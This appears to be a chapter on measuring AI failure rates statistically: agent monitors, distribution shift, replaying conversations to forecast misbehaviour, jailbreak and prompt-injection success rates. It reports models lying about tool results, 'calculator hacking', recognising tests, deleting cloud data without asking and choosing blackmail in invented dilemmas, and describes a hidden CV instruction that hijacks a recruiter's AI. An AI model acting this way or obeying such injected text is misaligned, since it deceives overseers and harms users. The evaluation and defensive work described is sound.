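*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors an agent while it works and checks each tool call before it takes effect. The check often depends on uncertain facts, such as whether a document contains personal data, and the monitor estimates each one with a classifier.

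In one example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message contains confidential information about a company and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that blocks only messages with a risk above 50% would let both through. But if the two facts are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is

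1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 59%.

Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the highest possible value, 70%, so their monitor would block the call.

Assuming independence can be far more misleading when harm requires two failures together. Suppose a name leaks only if two redaction tools both miss it, and each tool misses 1 name in 100. If their errors are independent, 1 name in 10,000 leaks, but if both tools miss the same unusual names, 1 in 100 leaks.

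To find the worst case exactly, the monitor would have to check every combination of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. It therefore tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. The resulting bound is never below the true worst case, but it can be above it, so the monitor may block harmless actions.

In this method, the tester samples labelled documents to measure how often each classifier or redaction tool fails, and uses the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval as the failure rate. Logical rules model how sensitive information passes from one file or tool to another. The method then gives an upper bound on the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy, given the agent's actions so far. Because the bound applies to the run in progress, it doesn't require a distribution of tasks, but it also doesn't predict how often the agent will fail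 in use. The paper assumes that an attacker can't change the tools' failure rates, although someone who can edit a document may be able to hide a name from the classifier.

### Stress-testing a language model that drives

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive stress testing to small language models that drive a simulated car. The model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The tester can hide sensor readings, add noise, reorder the description, remove worked examples or ask for a more aggressive driving style, which gives 240 combinations.

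The program freezes the traffic at one moment and searches the combinations with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more of its trials on sequences of changes that have already led to bad results. For each new combination, the program gets five decisions from the model. The search's reward is the increase in a severity score. One version of the score measures how much the five decisions differ, and another measures how badly they turn out in the simulator.

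Testing all 240 combinations at 20 moments takes 24,000 answers, so Chakraborty and colleagues also tried searches limited to about 60 combinations. On average, about 45% of all combinations produced more than two different decisions, and the share was almost the same among the combinations tried in the limited searches. A random choice of 60 combinations would also give about 45%, so a search that was good at finding unstable decisions should have found a higher share. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the limited search is an efficient substitute for testing every combination.

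The method gives no failure probability. It also ignores how likely each sensor fault is, so unlike the tests of ACAS X, it doesn't look for the most likely failure. Driving takes many steps, but the search covers only one decision at a time. The researchers did run ten complete driving episodes with the most harmful settings. Some ended in crashes, but the researchers found it hard to cause crashes consistently. They leave searches over several steps to future work.

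### The worst of many scenarios

A tester who tries many scenarios and reports the worst one can overstate its failure rate, because that scenario may look worst mainly by chance. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time in each of 100 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario 50 times. There is about a 70% chance that at least one scenario shows seven or more failures, an observed rate of at least 14%. The ordinary 95% interval for seven failures in 50 runs is 5.8% to 26.7%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

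This *selection error* affects only claims about how often the agent fails in the chosen scenario. The seven failures are real, so they still count as falsification. The simplest remedy is to run that scenario again and count only the new results. The tester can also use a wider interval that allows for all 100 comparisons. In this example, that interval would start at about 2.5%.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, propose a stricter procedure for a harder case, in which the tester first picks the best of several agent designs and then looks for the kinds of task where its advantage disappears:

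1. Divide the tasks at random into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all runs of the same task together.
2. On the discovery set, choose the best design and a rule that gives more weight to the tasks where its advantage is smallest. The rule may use only facts known before a run, such as the tools a task requires.
3. Fix both choices, and repeat the comparison on the confirmation set.
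4. Calculate error bounds that cover all the planned claims together. Make no claim if the rule depends on too few tasks or changes too much when the discovery data change slightly.

One study tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B in 480 runs, using three agent designs and running each design twice on 80 customer-service tasks. On the discovery tasks, a design that makes a plan and checks its own work succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than a basic design, a difference of three successes in 80 runs. On the confirmation tasks, the difference was zero. The procedure confirmed none of its ten planned claims for this model, and none for a second model.

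With only 40 confirmation tasks, these results don't show that the designs are equally good. In a simulation with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the procedure found and confirmed the weakness 65% of the time. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't be a substitute for adding new ones.

Xu and colleagues compare designs and don't estimate failure rates, but a tester could estimate a rate in the same way. The tester would search one set of tasks for the most dangerous kind, write down a definition of that kind, and measure the failure rate on tasks in a second set that fit the definition.

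### Why agent tests move into simulators

When a chat model fails a test, it produces harmful text that the developer can delete, but an agent that fails a test on a live system may do the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Methods that search for failures are designed to find more of them, which makes such harm more likely. Dantas and colleagues list a misconfigured software deployment and an unauthorised payment among the agent errors that can have irreversible effects.

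Mock tools, such as those in CART, avoid this risk. They also record every call, whereas a tester on a live system may not see everything the agent has changed.

Live systems also make it hard to keep runs independent. If an agent deletes a file or gets an account blocked, the next run starts from a different state. The statistical model checker that Blando and colleagues used resets the simulation before every run and gives it a new random seed. A tester can't do that with somebody else's website.

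A simulator solves these problems by replacing the real environment's distribution of replies, E, with one the tester has written, so the failure rate applies only to the simulated environment. Suppose a simulated manager answers every request for approval within a second, while real managers often take two days. An agent that never sends a file before getting approval in the simulator has never had to wait long for a reply. Three thousand runs without a failure would bound its failure rate with prompt managers at about 1 in 1,000, but would give no bound on how often it sends the file without approval when nobody replies promptly.

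## What if the inputs met in use differ from the inputs tested?

A bound from clean tests can carry over to different inputs only if the tester can put a limit on how much the inputs differ. Suppose the tester doesn't know the deployment distribution, but nobody is trying to make the system fail. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in the test and U(x) its probability in use, and let p(D) and p(U) be the corresponding failure probabilities.

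Converting the failure rate in the test to the failure rate in use requires assuming that the model's response to a given input doesn't change, so q(x), the chance of a failure on input x, is the same in both. The input has to include everything the model receives, such as the operator's instructions, tool results and earlier messages. If an operator rewrites the instructions after the test, the inputs have changed, even if users type the same words.

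### Two bounds on the new failure rate

The failure probability in use is

p(U) = Σ U(x) q(x) = Σ D(x) × [U(x) / D(x)] × q(x).

The ratio U(x) / D(x) is the weight from importance sampling, with the test distribution as the proposal. If the ratio is never above k, then replacing it with k can only raise the sum, so

p(U) ≤ k × p(D).

If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most k times that in the test. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.001 for the test distribution. If k is 10, the bound for use is 0.01, and the tester would need 30,000 tests with no failures to bring it back to 0.001.

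This bound can't be tightened without more information, because all the failures may lie among the inputs whose frequency rose by the largest factor. In the example of the bilingual hospitals, the dangerous questions became 10,000 times as common, and the failure probability rose by the same factor.

A tester may instead know only the *total variation distance* between the two distributions,

d = ½ × Σ |U(x) − D(x)|.

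This is the share of probability that would have to move from some inputs to others to turn D into U. The change in the failure probability is

p(U) − p(D) = Σ [U(x) − D(x)] × q(x).

Since q(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the model always fails on the inputs that have become more common and never fails on the others. The total increase in probability of the more common inputs is d, so

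p(U) ≤ p(D) + d.

| What the tester knows about the shift | Bound in use if p(D) is at most 0.001 | Bound in use if p(D) is at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| There is no shift | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| d = 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.050001 |
| k = 10, except for new inputs that make up 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.00101 |

If d, the share of use that differs from the test, is 0.05, a thousand times more testing hardly improves the bound on the failure rate. That 5% might fail every time, and tests on the other 95% can't rule this out. A claim of at most one failure in a million would require d to be below one in a million.

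The last row covers inputs that the test can't produce. If use contains even one such input, D(x) is zero for that input, so k is infinite and the k-fold bound is uninformative. You can't learn anything about q(x) for that input from tests drawn from D, however many you run. But if such inputs make up a share s of use, they add at most s to the failure probability. The bound is then k × p(D) + s, where k is calculated only over the inputs that the test can produce.

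### Estimating the size of the shift

Neither k nor d is easy to measure for text. Most prompts in a large sample are unique, so a prompt that appears once in use and never in the test may still be equally likely under both distributions.

A tester can count broader kinds of prompt instead. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the test and 20% of use. If the mix of questions within each kind stays the same, k is 4, and 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.004. But if bilingual dose questions have also become a larger share of the medical ones, the true k is higher, and counting medical questions won't reveal that.

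Counts of this sort can prove that d is large but not that it is small. If 30% of prompts in use have some feature and only 10% of test prompts do, d is at least 0.2. If the feature is equally common in both, the distributions may still differ in other ways. A tester who claims that d or k is small therefore needs a reason to expect the inputs to be similar, such as having drawn the test prompts from records of real use.

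### Tests in proportion to use

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's *operational profile* as its inputs and how often each occurs in operation. Testers choose cases in proportion to those frequencies, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until they have the required confidence that the failure rate meets the target. When a customer tests software from a supplier, the two agree on a profile and draw the test runs from it. The supplier's claim about the failure rate applies to that profile and may not hold for another.

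The article also describes a deliberate departure from the profile. Testers often limit repeated cases because a repeat is unlikely to reveal a new fault. Limiting repeats makes failures more frequent in the test than in use. In one project, Musa and Ackerman expected the failure rate in operation to be half the rate measured in testing. A shift in this direction is harmless if the testers know its size. Musa and Ackerman also recommended checking the failure rate after release, for instance by building a command counter into the product so that customers could report how much they had used it as well as how often it failed.

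Engineers were supposed to find the frequencies by talking to customers and studying existing systems. This is manageable for a cash machine, which offers a short list of operations. Nobody can write such a list for a chat service, but a company that already runs such a service can sample inputs from its logs.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its version of this *deployment simulation*. It is the method that Williams and colleagues tested, in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations. The developer then takes three more steps:

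1. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
2. Fix a grader for each known kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model.
3. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

The study's conversations dated from August 2025 to March 2026 and came from the "Thinking" versions of four models: about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

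Forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release. It then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in forbidden content (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for deliberately difficult prompts. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Including small changes, which are harder to predict and matter less, narrows the gap to 20 of 27 for replay and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts.

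The forecasts were also fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the observed rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
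|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate speech | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The actual rate of this behavior was 21 times the forecast, whereas simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

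Replay forecast 11 of the 20 behaviours better than the previous model's rates did, but its average score was no better. Its forecast was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, so these results support using replay to warn of large changes more than to measure each rate precisely.

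Replay did better than forecasts based on difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant. But Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the results, so they don't treat replay's advantage as a confirmed prediction.

The forecast and the real rate rely on the same graders, so an accurate forecast shows only that the team predicted what the graders would flag. If a grader misses half of all cases in both, comparing the two won't reveal these misses.

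### Where the errors came from

A replay can be wrong because people now send different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model works. The researchers separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2:

- Comparing the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4's real rates isolates errors in the simulated environment, because the conversations come from the right distribution.
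- Comparing the replays on the two sets of conversations isolates the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same.

The two errors can partly cancel. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look perfect.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference. Tools are another source of error, since a web search may return different results on a different day. In both cases, the model's input or the way it runs differs slightly from real use, so the assumption of an unchanged response fails.

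The factor of 2.5 is encouraging, but it describes only how much a change of conversations altered the rates of 20 known behaviours between two neighbouring releases, so it isn't a value of k. The rate of a rare failure that depends on one unusual kind of prompt could change by far more.

Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. A typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came with new releases. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation isn't purely due to changes in what users wrote. The researchers sampled from a long window to cover seasonal differences, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

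Later releases show how hard it is to check these forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened. It could still check the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, which gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also predicted changes by comparing simulations of the two models, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel.

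### Missing conversations and the smallest detectable rate

The sample came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, employees' conversations, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and traffic from the API that other companies use to build products. For a claim about all of OpenAI's traffic, k is infinite because the sample can't contain a conversation with an attached file. A claim about only the included traffic avoids this problem, but it gives little information about how the model behaves when it reads an attached contract or runs inside another company's product.

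The sample size also limits how rare a behavior the test can measure. In its shorter account, OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that 700,000 conversations would be enough to find, with 95% confidence, every kind that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations (about 1 in 35,000). The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds.

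Little evidence supports the assumption about the audit. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new misbehaviour known from these releases. The audit would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common. The example does show that replaying old conversations can reveal a behaviour absent from them, because the new model writes the replies.

For failures too rare to appear in a replay, the researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which would be a form of importance sampling. Another option is to extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts, but this has the weaknesses already described.

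### Can the model tell that it is in a replay?

Real conversations have another advantage over invented tests, which is that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this *evaluation awareness* in three ways, with GPT-5.2 writing the replies each time:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or from a test.
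- A monitor read the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test.
- Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

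The replay of GPT-5.2's own conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, and the separate copy judged 5.1% of the replayed conversations to be tests. Ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

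These figures also put a lower limit on the total variation distance, d. The judge flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations in ordinary tests but only 5.4% of those in real use, so d is at least 0.93. Adding d to a failure rate measured on such tests gives an upper bound of at least 93% on the failure rate in use, which is too loose to be useful. For the replay, the gap of 0.3 percentage points proves only that d is at least 0.003. It could be much larger, because the judge was looking only for signs of a test and could have missed other differences.

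According to a reply in the online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, prompt the model to make remarks about being in a test. This seems to happen in both real and simulated use. A realistic test environment therefore shouldn't remove every error that a real one would contain.

The measurements replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, but in a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation. The new model might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style, and the measurements don't test for this.

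### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed or disappeared, and testing on live systems is too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. The simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

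Another model tested the realism of the simulation by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and trying to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. The GPT-5.6 card reports a lower rate of 42% for a later version, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

One forecast has some support from later use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's work inside the company. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. These results cover use by OpenAI's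 own employees, whose tasks and permissions may differ greatly from those of customers.

The simulator works best when the new model acts like the old one. If both read the same file, the simulator can copy the recorded result. If the new model tries an approach that nobody had tried before, the simulator has to generate more of the environment's replies itself. Those runs are probably also the most likely to contain a new kind of failure.

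### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside researchers can't sample from OpenAI's logs, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Estimates from public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A model's full reasoning also helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. When the grader didn't have the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due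 to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is a useful test of how much the choice of conversations matters, because WildChat is a poor match for current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The total variation distance between WildChat and current traffic is probably large, yet most of the forecasts were of the right order of magnitude. The bounds describe the worst possible shift, and ordinary shifts often distort estimates of common behaviours much less.

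But the forecasts were much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. For six such behaviours, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few estimates close to zero may account for much of that figure, since the average error for misaligned behaviour in the same post is only 3.6-fold. Larger errors are still what we would expect from the infinite k, because a replay can't measure failures in situations that its conversations don't contain.

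### New uses, new tools and users who adapt

Private logs have the same limitation whenever a release changes what people can do with a model. In September 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Old chats and coding sessions probably contain few of the situations such an agent meets. Existing logs also contain no examples of a new tool's results or errors. Williams and colleagues warn that their findings don't show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly.

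Users also adapt to the model. If it can handle longer tasks, they give it those and check its work less often. In its account of safety problems with long-running models, OpenAI says that tests should match the length of real runs as well as their distribution. The company had paused internal use of one such model after several incidents.

Within a single conversation, a replay misses this adaptation because it stops after one reply. Suppose a new model is slightly more likely than the old one to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Each reply may look acceptable but lead the user to write a more extreme next message. That message won't be in the old log, which contains only what the user wrote to the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, possibly because simulated users don't adapt as real ones do, or because the effect is small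 for the behaviours the team tracked.

A limited trial release can supply some of the missing inputs. Suppose a new use will make up 2% of traffic. A developer who hasn't tested it has to add 0.02 to the bound on the overall failure rate. If 3,000 conversations sampled from a trial of the new use contain no failures, the 95% upper bound for that use is 0.001, and the developer has to add only 0.00002. A fairly small test is enough because the new use is a small share of traffic.

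The calculation assumes that people in the trial behave like later users. Volunteers may be more experienced or more careful, and their habits may change as they learn what the model can do. The real conversations used to check the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from the second and third weeks after its release, too early to include changes in use that take months to develop.

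## What does a failure rate mean when an attacker chooses the inputs?

The bounds for a limited shift depend on k, the largest factor by which any input becomes more common in use than in testing. An attacker can send one prompt over and over, however rare it is among ordinary users, so no useful k exists. The failure rate for ordinary users therefore puts no limit on how often the attacker succeeds.

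### The worst single input

Let x* be the input with the highest failure probability. Whatever distribution U the attacker uses,

p(U) = Σ U(x) q(x) ≤ q(x*),

because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. An attacker who sends only x* reaches this limit. If the distribution may be anything, the worst-case failure probability is therefore that of the worst single input:

max over U of p(U) = max over x of q(x).

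For an attacker who sends only x*, k is 1 / D(x*), so the bound from the failure rate p(D) in ordinary traffic becomes

q(x*) ≤ p(D) / D(x*).

Suppose a tester knows that p(D) is exactly one in a billion, and that x* makes up one in a trillion ordinary prompts. The formula then gives q(x*) an upper bound of 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Most exact strings of fifty words are far rarer than one in a trillion, which makes the bound even looser.

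A search can show that the maximum failure rate across prompts is high, but showing that it is low takes an argument that covers every prompt. Such a guarantee would be valuable because users would no longer need to know which inputs matter in their application, as *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) points out. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives such guarantees for certain defences that add randomness. Most of the non-random defences it tested had almost no worst-case robustness, though it notes that they may still be useful in practice.

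*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training image classifiers to withstand most small changes to an image instead of all of them. This suits random noise, but an attacker looks for the changes that still cause errors.

### What an attacker has to spend

Testers can still measure how hard it is to find an input that causes a failure, usually as the probability that a specified attacker succeeds within N queries. A *threat model* specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

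This is again a statistical claim, but the distribution is now over attackers and their goals. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by a rule for what counts as success, a probability distribution over harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The choice of goals can distort the measured success rate. In one published set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten concerned political activities, and the reported success rate for that category was above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

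An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next prompt makes queries that depend on one another, so the tester can treat the attacker's whole campaign as one test, like an agent's run. If 299 independent attackers make 1,000 queries each and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 queries is 1%. The bound covers only attackers drawn from the same population, so a test with hired students gives no bound for a state intelligence agency.

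The benefit of extra attempts depends on how the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every goal has the same 1% chance, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each goal can expect to achieve about 63% of them. If the attack always succeeds on 1% of the goals and never on the rest, 100 attempts at each goal still achieve 1%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between goals to forecast the effect of a larger budget. They assume that the chances of success on different goals follow a Beta distribution. If S(n) is the share of goals reached within n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

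S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues estimate the exponent α from the small test. It is lower if more goals have a tiny chance of success. If 100 attempts reach 60% of the goals and α is 0.2, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75%. Across their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. In one comparison, an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks needs to state the number of attempts. They warn that the fitted values describe the chosen set of goals and may change with it.

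With enough tries, plain requests may do almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a failure. The best attack in a published comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

A tester can also measure how much working time an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the expert time needed has risen for some models. Computer Weekly reports that it rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. These times are for the first person to find a method. Once that person publishes it, everyone else may need almost no time to use it.

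### A day of mixed traffic

Suppose a large chat service receives a billion messages a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is an attack.

| Kind of message | Messages a day | Chance of failure | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| Attack | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

Attacks make up 0.001% of the traffic and cause about 91% of the failures. Making the model ten times safer for ordinary users would reduce daily failures from 110 to 101, but halving the success rate of attacks instead would reduce them to 60.

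A random sample of a million messages would contain about ten attacks and have a 90% chance of containing no failures. The developer would learn more by testing attacks and other messages separately. A sample of 10,000 attacks would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate that between about 0.8% and 1.2% of attacks succeed. To estimate the total number of failures, the developer multiplies each failure rate by the number of messages of that kind and adds the results.

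Ordinary users will probably cause about ten failures again next week, because they aren't trying to cause any. The attackers' total may change. If one attacker finds a prompt that always works and the others copy it, all 10,000 attacks will succeed instead of a hundred. The overall failure rate will then rise about 91-fold, with no change in the model or in the number of attacks. The developer can therefore measure the current rate of successful attacks but has little basis for assuming that it will stay the same.

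### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

A stored set of attacks is a sample of what attackers did in the past. If a new model resists 990 of 1,000 stored attacks, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all and keeps the ten that work will then succeed nearly every time. Developers also fix the weaknesses that known attacks exploit, so the measured rate falls even if the model has other, untested weaknesses.

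In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest attack in a public test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The model is now old, but the result shows how much a fixed test can underestimate the risk from attackers who adapt. In a more recent public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against every model.

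### Agents read what other people write

An attacker doesn't need to be the user. An agent that reads email, web pages or shared files takes in text from people its user has never met, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's AI system approve it. The language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them.

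In the formula for an agent's run, the attacker controls part of E, the distribution of what the environment returns. Even a perfect sample of users' tasks may not give a developer a bound on the failure rate, because a harmless request to summarise a page can lead to an attack if the page contains the attacker's instructions. One page can also reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack works on 1% of them, the attacker controls 100 agents.

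When CAISI tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each task would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task, because an average can combine results for tasks as different as sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files.

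### When the developer trains on the failures

A test can also underestimate the failure rate if the developer has trained the model on failures the test found earlier. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs, and a test of 1,000 prompts finds ten failures. The developer trains the model on those ten prompts, and in the worst case it learns the right answers to them and nothing else. It now passes all 1,000 prompts, which would ordinarily give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, but it would still fail on about 1% of fresh prompts. The training might instead have fixed the underlying problem, but the developer can't tell which happened by rerunning the old prompts.

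The calculation fails because it assumes the model was fixed before the tester drew the prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out test set gives a valid confidence interval only for a predictor that is independent of that set. Training on the test prompts breaks this independence, and so does choosing between versions of a model by their test scores, even if no prompt enters the training data.

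Data science competitions on Kaggle show the effect. Competitors submit a model, see its score on a hidden test set, and submit an improved one. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on new data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that comparing the two scores often reveals that competitors had fitted their models to the reused test set.

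The textbook remedy is to draw a fresh sample for each new version, so the number of prompts grows in proportion to the number of versions. Supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure for each version, or about 30,000 prompts for ten versions. If the developer had fixed all the versions in advance, the same prompts could test them all, and the number needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

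A cheaper remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. If everything the developer has learned from a test set fits into k bits, the developer could have built at most 2^k different versions in response. The chance of a false bound is then at most 2^k times what it would be for one version fixed in advance. After ten "pass" or "fail" results, k is 10 and the multiplier is 1,024. To keep the total risk at 5%, the next version must pass about 9,900 tests from the reused set without a failure, instead of 2,995. But if the developer reads even one failing prompt of fifty words, k may rise by hundreds of bits, which would make the bound useless. The method therefore conflicts with the usual reason for finding failures, which is to study and repair them.

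Dwork and colleagues also describe *Thresholdout*, a program through which the analyst queries the test set. It compares the results on the training data and the test set. If they are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns a value with random noise added. The noise limits how much the analyst can learn about any one test item.

Fresh samples restore the bound only for the distribution the tester draws them from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that put a model in invented dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% with examples that also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with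 more of these examples.

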